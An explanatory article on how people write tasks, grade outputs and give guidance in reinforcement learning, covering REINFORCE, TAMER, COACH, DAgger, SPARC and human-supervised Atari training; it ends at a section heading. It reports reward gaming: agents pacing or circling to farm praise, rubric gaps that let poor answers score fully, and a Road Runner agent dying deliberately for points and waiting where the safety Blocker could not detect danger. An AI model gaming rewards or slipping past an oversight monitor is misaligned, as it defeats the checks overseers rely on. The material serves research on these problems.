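# Human trainers in reinforcement learning: writing tasks, grading outputs and giving guidance

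## The three jobs people do when a system learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that measures how good the result was, and changes so that well-scored behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers apply the method to robots, games and, since 2019, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sometimes the task already provides a score, as in a video game, but for many tasks people have to supply one. People also invent the problems the system practises on and help it when it gets stuck. A human trainer is anyone who does any of this work.

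Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, introduces learning by trial and error with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a score of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, because those choices lead to more 1s.

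The number is called the reward, and a negative reward is a penalty. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action, so the system can behave differently in the same situation. One complete try at a task is an attempt, which most technical papers call a "rollout".

For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the attempt is the whole answer. The model picks the answer word by word, but the reward usually arrives once, at the end. You can't tell from a mark of 0.4 on a two-page answer which sentence earned it, and the simpler algorithms give every word the same share of the credit or blame. As Lambert points out, a language model, unlike the thermostat, has already learned from a huge amount of text, so its behaviour isn't random at the start.

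### The update

The learning itself happens in a small adjustment that follows each batch of attempts. In its simplest form, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, the adjustment for one attempt fits on one line:

θ ← θ + α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

- θ stands for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.
- x is the task, and y is one attempt at it.
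- π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to attempt y when it faces task x.
- ∇ log π(y | x) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It is the direction in which to move the parameters so that y becomes more likely.
- r is the reward for the attempt.
- b is the baseline, for example the average reward of the policy's attempts at the same task.
- α is the step size, a small positive number.

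*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same expression averaged over a batch of attempts. The difference r − b, called the advantage, measures how much better this attempt did than the policy usually does in the same situation. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, which is also how *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) interprets the policy gradient.

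Suppose four attempts at one task earn rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Their average is 0.4, so the advantages are −0.2, −0.2, 0 and +0.4. The update pushes the policy away from the two weak attempts and towards the strong one, and the attempt at the average changes nothing. A reward of 0.4 would have counted as a success for a policy that usually scores 0.1.

The logarithm comes from differentiating the expected reward, which training aims to raise. The expected reward is the sum over all possible attempts of π(y | x) times r. Its derivative is a sum of terms of the form r · ∇π, and because ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, that sum is an average of r · ∇ log π over attempts that the policy itself produces. Anyone can estimate this average by letting the policy make some attempts and scoring them. A person can supply the reward because r appears only as a number, and nobody has to differentiate it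 or write down how it came about.

Subtracting the baseline b does not change the result on average, as long as b does not depend on the particular attempt, because the probabilities of all attempts always add up to one. It does make the estimate steadier. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that raw rewards can fluctuate widely, which makes updates noisy and training unstable. More complex algorithms also limit the size of each step or penalise the policy for drifting far from its starting point, but Lambert treats them as extensions of the same basic expression.

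### Where people come in

Human trainers can affect three parts of that line. Those who write the tasks choose x, which determines the situations the policy practises. Those who grade the attempts set r, which determines the direction of the change. Those who give guidance affect y by helping the policy produce successful attempts that it would hardly ever have produced alone.

A policy needs guidance when it fails every attempt at a task. Every reward is then 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0, and the policy does not change, however much computing the attempts used. It also learns nothing from a task it always solves. For the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. Several of them wanted a minimum success rate of around 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success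 in 64 or 128 attempts. At a success rate of 2 per cent, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 27 per cent chance of containing no success. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 94 per cent.

Rare successes also count for less when they occur. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) shows that REINFORCE in effect weights each prompt by the policy's probability of success on it. A task that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts has a fiftieth of the weight of one that it solves half the time. Without intervention, training therefore concentrates on tasks that the policy can nearly do already.

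### One task, from writing to hint

Contract review is a useful example, because it takes professional knowledge and has no single correct answer. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes an open language model for Japanese law, includes a contract review test. The model receives a scenario and one clause proposed by the other side, and has to list the risks for its client, suggest points to negotiate and redraft the clause. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then marks the answer against three to six checklist points taken from an official commentary, which a committee drafted under lawyers' supervision. Every open model and training recipe that the developers tried covered between 17 and 27 per cent of the points. Even Opus covered only 47.5 per cent, and that figure may be inflated, because language models tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges.

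A commercial lawyer might write a new task of this type for training. The client is a small software company that is about to sell 60 per cent of its shares to an investor. The draft contract allows the customer to terminate without payment on a "change of control", defined several pages earlier to include any transfer of more than half the shares. The client's own fundraising would therefore trigger that right. The lawyer writes the prompt, attaches the contract and draws up a marking scheme that gives 0.6 for spotting this danger and 0.1 for each of four routine points. The prompt and contract fix x, and the marking scheme will be used to set r.

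The policy makes eight attempts. All of them miss the connection between the definition and the share sale, so the lawyer marks them down. This kind of grading is slow. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), researchers asked four lawyers how they review another lawyer's output. One described comparing each sentence of an answer with the relevant part of the contract, searching the contract for key words to check for omissions, and scrolling through the whole document again at the end. The update uses only the one number that this reading produces for each attempt.

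If the eight numbers lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and average 0.3, the best attempt has an advantage of +0.1 and becomes more likely, even though it missed the one thing that mattered. The policy will get better at the routine points, but it will not learn to connect the definition with the share sale, because no attempt has done so and the update can only strengthen what the policy has produced.

The lawyer then adds a hint to compare the definition of "change of control" with the client's plans for the year. A hint is partial help that the policy receives in training but not later. With it, three of the next eight attempts find the danger and score 0.9, while the other five score 0.3. The average rises to 0.525, so the three good attempts each have an advantage of +0.375. The hint changed which attempts the policy produced, without the lawyer writing the answer or changing the marking scheme.

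If the hint stays in x during the update, the policy gets better at answering the question with the hint, but that improvement may not carry over to the question without it. If developers remove the hint from x before the update, they train the policy directly to answer unaided, but the attempts then come from a different source than the policy being trained. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* shows that when attempts come from any other generator, the update need not match the true gradient. Developers can get around this in several ways, including using the model with the hint as a teacher for the same model without it.

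In practice the jobs overlap. The lawyer who described the sentence-by-sentence check also reported going back to the prompt when an answer had missed something, and sometimes making it more prescriptive. A grader who does this is also writing tasks or giving guidance. People often guide a robot by intervening during its attempt. They stop it, correct it or take over the controls, so part of the attempt is their own.

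### Where the reward comes from

A lawyer can mark eight contract reviews in an afternoon, but ten thousand tasks with 64 attempts each would produce 640,000 reviews, far more than one lawyer could mark. Developers have therefore settled on several ways to turn human judgement into the reward, r.

The most direct job is to watch the system and reward or punish it immediately. In COACH, an early algorithm that works this way, the person's positive and negative signals replace the advantage in the policy update. The policy learns from the person with no intermediate system, but it stops learning when the person leaves.

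A reward model removes that limit. People judge a sample of outputs, usually by choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a separate network learns to predict their judgements. Its predictions then serve as r for attempts that no person has read. Direct reward and reward models can overlap. In TAMER, another early system, people scored an agent's actions as it went along, but the system also fitted a model to their scores and used that model to train the policy.

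People can also write down in advance what counts as success. If an answer is checkable, a program called a verifier can mark it. Lambert gives the example of a question about the sum of all primes below 20, for which the program checks for 77 and awards 1 or 0. For computer code, the verifier runs the code on known cases and checks the results. The lawyer's marking scheme is another example. It is a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria, which a language model can use to grade any number of attempts. In both cases, people exercise their judgement before the attempts instead of after them, and the person who wrote the test or the rubric may never see the policy's attempts.

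These arrangements fail in different ways. A person grading attempts as they happen may be tired or slow. A reward model may predict badly for answers unlike those that people judged, and a verifier or rubric may have a gap that lets a poor attempt earn full marks. Barber and Denain found that people in the industry consistently said the most important quality of a training task is that it resists this last kind of failure.

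### Reward and demonstration

All of these methods differ from learning by demonstration, in which a person writes the answer and the model learns to reproduce it. For language models this usually goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. The update looks almost the same:

θ ← θ + α · ∇ log π(y* | x)

Here y* is the person's text, which replaces the policy's own attempt, and the factor r − b is gone. The update moves the policy towards y* regardless of what the policy would have written, and no term in it can push the policy away from a mistake. With a reward, the person needs to recognise a good contract review but not to write one, and the policy may find a better answer than the grader would have written. But a demonstration conveys far more than a single number, and it works even where the policy's own attempts all fail.

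The choice between them depends on what is easier to get. Barber and Denain note that supervised fine-tuning needs only one good example, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ in quality and a grader who can reliably tell them apart. *XLaw-JP-27B* used demonstrations. To get reliable training answers, it inserted known one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party, into 322 sound clauses. The version of the model with added contract training still covered only 24 per cent of the checklist points, and the paper concludes that closing the gap would probably take reviews written by experts or by a stronger model.

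Most language models in use learned first from demonstrations and then from rewards. Laboratories also reuse successful attempts from reinforcement learning as demonstrations for later models, so a grader can also decide what another model copies.

Because so much depends on these judgements, three questions about the people who make them recur throughout the history of the practice. The first is who does the work, and when it takes a lawyer rather than a volunteer with a button. The second is how consistent they are, since two graders who disagree about the same attempt can push the policy in opposite directions. The third is whether human trainers can still tell a good attempt from one that only looks good as the systems produce longer and more expert work.

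## People rewarding and punishing simple agents, 2005 to 2017

The first researchers who let people control the reward left the learning algorithm almost unchanged and had a person supply the reward with a button or a mouse. In the early 2000s, research groups used this approach with a robotic dog, an animated dog and a chat-room program called Cobot. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, pointed out two assumptions behind such systems. Designers treated a person's reward as no different from one that the environment produces. They also assumed that the person was always judging something the agent (the program or robot that acts and learns) had just done. Later experiments contradicted both assumptions.

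### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz and the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal used a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen to find out how people use a reward signal. The player trains Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn, pick up an object, put it down or use it on another object. The objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray. Sophie can hold only one at a time, so a successful sequence can take 28 actions. Putting the eggs in the oven ends the attempt with a penalty of 1, and every step short of the goal carries a penalty of 0.04. The player can add any reward between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse up or down.

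Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward for each action in each situation. It favours actions with high estimates and corrects an estimate after every reward.

Eighteen people took part in the first study. Thomaz and Breazeal report in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an article with the same title as the thesis, that each earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone at the end. The researchers told players that they could give feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. Players could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The learning algorithm ignored these clicks, but they let the researchers see what the players meant.

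Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf. Both objects start there, and no sensible sequence of actions returns them there empty, so the players could not have been rewarding something Sophie had done well. They meant "pick this up next". For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. Thomaz and Breazeal concluded in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) that people use reward to guide future actions as well as to judge past ones. Q-learning credits every reward to the last action, so a player who rewarded the bowl might have reinforced a pointless left turn.

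On average, 69.8 per cent of the players' rewards were positive, and most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, before Sophie could do much right. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters, and many players said that they gave more once they saw the rewards working. The researchers had expected people to tire and give less feedback over time, as Cobot's users had.

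Thomaz and Breazeal then added a separate way for trainers to give guidance. Trainers could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, and Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action to give them time to do so. If a square appeared, the robot chose at random among the actions that involved that object. Otherwise it chose using its own estimates. The reward worked as before, so guidance changed which actions Sophie tried but not how the algorithm scored them.

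Thomaz trained twenty agents on a simplified version of the task, ten with guidance and ten without. Ordinary players then trained Sophie on the game, one group with guidance and another with feedback only.

| Reduction with guidance | Thomaz as trainer | Ordinary players |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 30% | 48.8% |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 39% | 54.9% |
| Failed attempts | 48% | 37.5% |
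| Failed attempts before the first success | 45% | 41.2% |
| Different situations visited | 40% | 49.6% |

Without guidance, ordinary players needed an average of 816 actions. Guidance saved them an even larger share of the actions than it saved the expert. The ordinary players' results are also better evidence, because the expert figures come from one person who knew the experiment's purpose. Guidance helped mainly by narrowing the search. Guided agents spent 72.4 per cent of their time in situations on a reasonably short route to a finished cake, compared with 60.3 per cent for unguided agents.

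People also adjusted their guidance to what they could see of the agent. In another version, Sophie acted only after looking at each object it might use. Players then gave less guidance when the robot had few options and more when it had many.

### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

The players' generosity matters because most reinforcement learning algorithms add up future rewards. They usually multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

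Suppose that an agent stands three steps from its goal, where the attempt ends. A friendly trainer gives +1 for each step closer and 0 for each step away. Walking straight to the goal earns:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

Stepping forward and back for ever earns:

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.656 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The agent therefore gets more discounted reward if it never reaches the goal. It gets even more by walking to the last square before the goal and pacing back and forth there, for a total of about 5.74. In this example, turning back earns more than entering the goal whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62.

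The trainer could prevent this by giving −1 for every step away, which would cut the value of pacing from the start to about 0.53. But people seldom punish that consistently. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, checked the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car. Forty-five of them gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game. A large bonus at the goal can also help, but not at a discount factor of 1, where an endless loop with any net praise has infinite value. Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem.

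An engineer who writes the rewards can avoid this problem with a rule that a trainer with two keys could not follow. Bahrpeyma explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that if every situation has a fixed score, an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged when it equals the discounted score of the new situation minus the score of the old one. In the example, let each square's score be minus its distance from the goal. A step from three squares away to two then earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2, and the step back earns −0.7. Walking to the goal and pacing forever now both earn a discounted total of exactly 3, so any reward for the task itself determines which is better.

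### TAMER: predicting the trainer

TAMER avoids the loop because it never adds up future feedback. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences of an action before praising it. The feedback is then a verdict on the action itself, and the agent only has to learn which verdict to expect. Each round goes as follows:

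1. The program describes the situation s and each possible action a by a list of numbers, f.
2. A model predicts the trainer's feedback for each action by multiplying these numbers by adjustable weights, w, and adding up the results.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction.
4. The trainer may press a key for praise or punishment, which sends the feedback h.
5. If h is not zero, the program corrects the weights in proportion to the error: w ← w + α · (h − w·f) · f.

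Here α is again a small step size. The agent does not update its predictions when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied. In most cases the agent also doesn't need to try random actions, since repeated punishment lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher one.

In the three-step example, TAMER learns to predict 1 for a step closer to the goal and 0 for a step away. It steps closer from each of the three squares and reaches the goal. The loop's larger total doesn't affect its choices, because the discount factor is effectively 0.

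Matching a trainer's signal to the right action is harder in a fast task. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and in Mountain Car, where a car must rock between two hills to gain momentum, the agent took a new action roughly every 0.15 seconds. TAMER therefore spread each signal evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the key press. If the press came just as an action ended, that action would get no credit, the one before it 25 per cent, and the two before that 37.5 per cent each.

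Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents, and at least a quarter of each group could not program. The Tetris agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines by their third game. The best programs that learned without a trainer had learned nothing by then, but they eventually did far better, and one reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. During the first five attempts at Mountain Car, TAMER beat a conventional algorithm tuned for long-run results, and the two were about level afterwards. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

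Human feedback therefore helped these agents learn quickly at first, but other programs that learned from the task's own score ended up performing much better. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it.

Knox and Stone later tested whether the short horizon was responsible for TAMER's success. They took models of the feedback given by 19 Mountain Car trainers and used a conventional algorithm to maximise the predicted feedback at different discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents collected more predicted praise as their driving got worse. The researchers watched five of them, and all five were going round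 in circles.

These trainers had worked with TAMER, so they might have given different feedback to an agent that planned further ahead. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained an agent live in a maze of 30 squares, at one of five discount factors. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. The difference in success between discount factors of 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been. Thirty-five of the 42 trainers created at least one loop in which the agent received more praise than punishment. One trainer whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 noticed that it hardly reacted to praise and that only punishment worked.

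An agent with a short horizon learns only which action the trainer likes in each place. It does not learn the task's goal, so it cannot find a new route when something blocks the old one. The case for a discount factor of 0 also depends on praise stopping when the agent reaches the goal. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone successfully trained agents with longer horizons on tasks that continue indefinitely.

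TAMER uses a weighted sum, which limits what it can learn to predict. Deep TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues published in 2018, uses a deep neural network instead, so the agent can learn from screen images. It keeps TAMER's short horizon.

### Feedback as evidence

TAMER still reads the size of a signal as a measure of how good an action is. In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed to treat feedback as evidence about which action is right. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the trainer labels an action correctly with some probability C. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action, and the chances were even beforehand, the probability that the action is right is:

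C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C, the probability that the trainer's feedback is correct, is 0.8, each approval of an action multiplies the odds that the action is right by four. One approval gives a probability of 80 per cent, and two more approvals than disapprovals give 94 per cent. If C is 0.5, the trainer is guessing and feedback has no effect. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the agent's own experience of the task, so an unreliable trainer has less influence than a reliable one. Here too, the agent cannot accumulate value by repeating a loop, because approvals in different places are evidence about separate choices.

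This works if the right answer stays the same while the agent learns. TAMER's predictions also stabilize only if the trainer gives similar feedback each time the agent takes the same action.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested that assumption with a virtual dog. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, they set a slider between −50 (labelled as a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats).

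The dog's behaviour followed a script. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. All participants therefore judged the same first step at the same point in the session, so differences in tiredness could not explain the result.

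| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Individual answers varied a lot, with standard deviations above 20, and the positive result for the bad dog was only just significant by the usual test. The difference between the bad-dog group and the other two was clearer (p < 0.01). These answers are contradictory if a program treats them as estimates of one fixed value for the detour.

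MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. If the bad route is worth 2 points, the detour 5 and the best route 10, the detour has an advantage of +3 for a dog that always takes the bad route, 0 for one that already takes the detour, and −5 for one that takes the best route. This proposal also explains why trainers reduce their praise as an agent masters a task, since the advantage of an action falls to 0 once the agent always chooses it. But it only loosely fits the experiment, because people punished the unchanged "alright" dog, for which the advantage would be 0, about as severely as the dog that had got worse, apparently because they expected progress.

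The team's algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the person's feedback f directly into the policy update:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

This is the update from the first section with f in place of r − b. The baseline b is unnecessary if the trainer already compares each action with the agent's usual behaviour.

The version for robots adds a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that a signal also affects the decisions that led up to it. The researchers tried it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer, a co-author of the paper, used a Nintendo Wii controller to send +1, −1 or +4. With +1 and −1, the weight of past actions halved about every half second. With +4, halving took almost four minutes, longer than any training session, so this signal rewarded nearly everything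 the robot had done in the session.

The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The trainer used a technique from animal training to teach one of them. The robot first learned to follow a pink ball, then followed it to a cylinder and received a reward of +4. Afterwards it went to the cylinder without the ball.

With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills. The lesson with the ball as a lure failed because TAMER cannot reward a long series of past actions. In the other task, going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the robot drifted off course because training with the cylinder had made it forget part of what it had learned about the ball. The researchers deliberately reproduced this forgetting. They used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and they taught it to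 drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded it once for staying.

The failure comes from TAMER's rule, which treats each reward as evidence of what an action is worth. Suppose the quick rewards had added up to a prediction of 5 for staying, while the prediction for driving forward was 3. A single +1 then counts as evidence that staying is worth only 1, so the prediction for staying drops. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action more likely. This was a demonstration by one expert with no measured success rates, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often ordinary trainers would cause it.

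### Matching the algorithm to the trainer

Whether COACH or TAMER learns better depends on what the trainer's feedback means. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that in MacGlashan and colleagues' work with simulated feedback, an algorithm's success depended critically on whether it received the kind of feedback it was designed for.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed three kinds of trainer. The first rewards each action only for its immediate result, the second gives 1 for the right action and 0 for any other, and the third reports the action's advantage. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy with the first two trainers because it ignores the discount factor. For example, if one path gives a reward of 4 now and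 10 a step later, and another gives 10 now, the second is better at any discount factor below 0.6, but COACH would still take the first. Their variant, E-COACH, gives later steps less weight, and they proved that it converges for all three trainers. In general, it converges to a policy that no small change would improve, which may not be the best one.

TAMER does better than the original COACH when the trainer marks actions right or wrong, because TAMER is designed for that kind of feedback. It did badly in a simulated 10-by-10 grid when the trainer rewarded only immediate results, because neither TAMER nor the trainer took later results into account. With advantage feedback, TAMER did poorly in the grid but well in other experiments.

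TAMER also keeps one advantage in a case that the proof for E-COACH does not cover. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that a perfect agent earns 1 at every step forever. The trainer in the three-step example gives this kind of feedback but stops at the goal. An algorithm that maximises the discounted sum of this feedback, as E-COACH does, would still pace back and forth, while TAMER would walk to the goal.

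All these proofs require a trainer who follows one rule throughout, but real trainers change. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on GUIDE, a system in which a person continuously scores an agent during visual tasks. GUIDE's agents did much better when the people scoring them had stronger cognitive skills of certain kinds. People's standards also shift during a session, so *Pref-GUIDE* uses their scores only to compare moments close together in time.

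## Stepping in to correct agents and robots, 2010 to 2026

Unlike a reward, which comes after an action, a trainer who steps in during a robot's attempt can prevent an accident and show the robot what to do instead. Learning from such interventions began as a way to fix a weakness in learning by demonstration.

### Why copied policies do not recover

Suppose a program learns to steer a car by copying recordings of a person driving many laps of a track. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings hardly ever show a car at the edge. When the program makes a small error and drifts outwards, it has no example of how to get back. It is then more likely to make another error and move even further from anything in the recordings. Recording more laps by the same driver does not help, because those laps also stay near the middle.

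Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. Let ε be the error rate, meaning how often the policy departs from the expert's choice in the situations that the expert meets. If a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as:

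T²ε

With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, this is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so the policy could get every step wrong. A policy that agrees with the expert 99 per cent of the time could do this if it disagrees only on the first step, because it may then never reach the situations in which it agrees. If an error is instead equally likely at every step and the policy never recovers from one, it spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off course.

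Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a policy to copy the expert.
2. The policy performs the task.
3. The expert labels each situation that the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken.
4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about:

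uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, u is 1, and an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps gives a cost of about 1, compared with 100 for plain copying. If recovery takes five steps, the cost is about 5. Doubling the length of the task doubles these figures but quadruples the bound for plain copying.

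The guarantee loses its advantage over copying when nobody can undo a mistake, because u can then be as large as T. It also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task. An error rate of 1 per cent may be harder to reach when the data include the awkward positions the learner gets into.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A policy that copied a person's steering kept falling off, however many laps it learned from. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy that copied it often got stuck in front of obstacles. DAgger's policies learned to get free because the expert had labelled those positions.

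When a task moves quickly, people find it hard to label the right action, such as how far they would turn the wheel of a car that someone else is driving. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2018, the trainer watches and takes over when the policy does badly, and the program learns from the trainer's actions during the takeover.

### Who decides when help comes

In HG-DAgger, the trainer decides when to help, so has to watch the whole time. In ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, the robot requests help when a situation looks unfamiliar or failure looks likely, within a limit on the trainer's time. The trainer can do other work in between, but the robot won't request help if it is confident and wrong. A robot that requests help regardless of what the person wants it to do can also be frustrating to teach, as Senft, Baxter and colleagues mention in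 *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017).

In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Torrey and Taylor studied a trained teacher program that could tell a student program what to do only a limited number of times. The teacher could use up its advice at the start or save it for situations in which the choice mattered. They measured a situation's importance as the gap between the teacher's estimates of future reward for the best and worst available actions. If three moves in Pac-Man are worth 50, 48 and 45 points, the gap is 5 and advice is hardly worth giving. If the third move instead runs into a ghost and is worth −200, the gap is 250. In Pac-Man and Mountain Car, the effect of the same amount of advice depended on when the student received it.

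A human teacher rarely has such estimates for every action. But if the learner shows what it is about to do, the teacher can give advice only when the learner is wrong.

### Controlling a robot or rewarding it

Senft and colleagues built a system called SPARC on this idea. They rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game from the previous section, but in their version the trainer never had to give a reward explicitly. Before each action, the robot looked at the object or place it was about to use and waited two seconds. If the trainer did nothing, the robot went ahead and the program recorded a reward of 0.25. If the trainer clicked on something else, the robot did that instead and the program recorded a reward of 0.5.

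Forty people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, used both SPARC and a version of the original system, in which they rewarded actions and could point to objects. Half used SPARC first, and everyone had three sessions with each system.

| | SPARC | Rewards and pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Median teaching time, first session with the first system | 9.0 minutes | 16.3 minutes |
| Median teaching time, third session with the first system | 2.5 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
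| Mean workload after the first system (higher is harder) | 8.95 | 12.9 |
| Participants who preferred it | 38 | 2 or fewer |

Robots taught with SPARC also completed more of the recipe and failed less often during teaching. Only 12.5 per cent of participants managed to teach the whole recipe with rewards. Ten people nevertheless found rewards the more natural method, some because the robot seemed to think for itself.

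The experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Its learning algorithm did not pass rewards back from later actions to earlier ones, so trainers had to reward every correct action, and many did not do so consistently. In Thomaz and Breazeal's study, only one of 13 players had failed, although those players knew more about machine learning. The kitchen also responds to each action the same way every time, so a robot could succeed by repeating the trainer's sequence.

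The results for safety are more convincing. One of the researchers taught the robot five times with each system, using the best possible strategy. The robot still failed an average of 3.2 times per session with rewards, but it never failed with SPARC, because the trainer could stop a bad action before it happened.

### Blocking disasters in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a program could take over this kind of supervision. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked any disastrous action. The system then substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. A second program, the Blocker, learned from the person's decisions which actions to block. After about 4.5 hours the person left, and the Blocker did the job for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

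The researchers had to decide what would count as a disaster in each game. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting the agent's own defences, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. They chose disasters that a person could avert at the last moment without being good at the game.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every disaster by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing them.

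Penalties without blocking did not work as well. The agents caused far fewer disasters but never stopped causing them entirely. In Pong, this was because the network kept forgetting to avoid disasters as it learned other things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a disastrous action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent therefore still needed the Blocker after training.

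Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels. With the new Blocker, the agent still died once every 10,000 frames, compared with once every 200 without oversight.

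Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time, C, with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

- t is the time a person needs for each observation.
- ρ is the number of observations for each disastrous one.
- N is the number of disastrous examples that the Blocker needs.

For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 gives about 4.4 hours. But ρ was this low only because an untrained agent attempts disasters all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days of continuous watching, or about 333 eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimated it would take at least a year. They concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments.

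### Learning from the moment of a takeover

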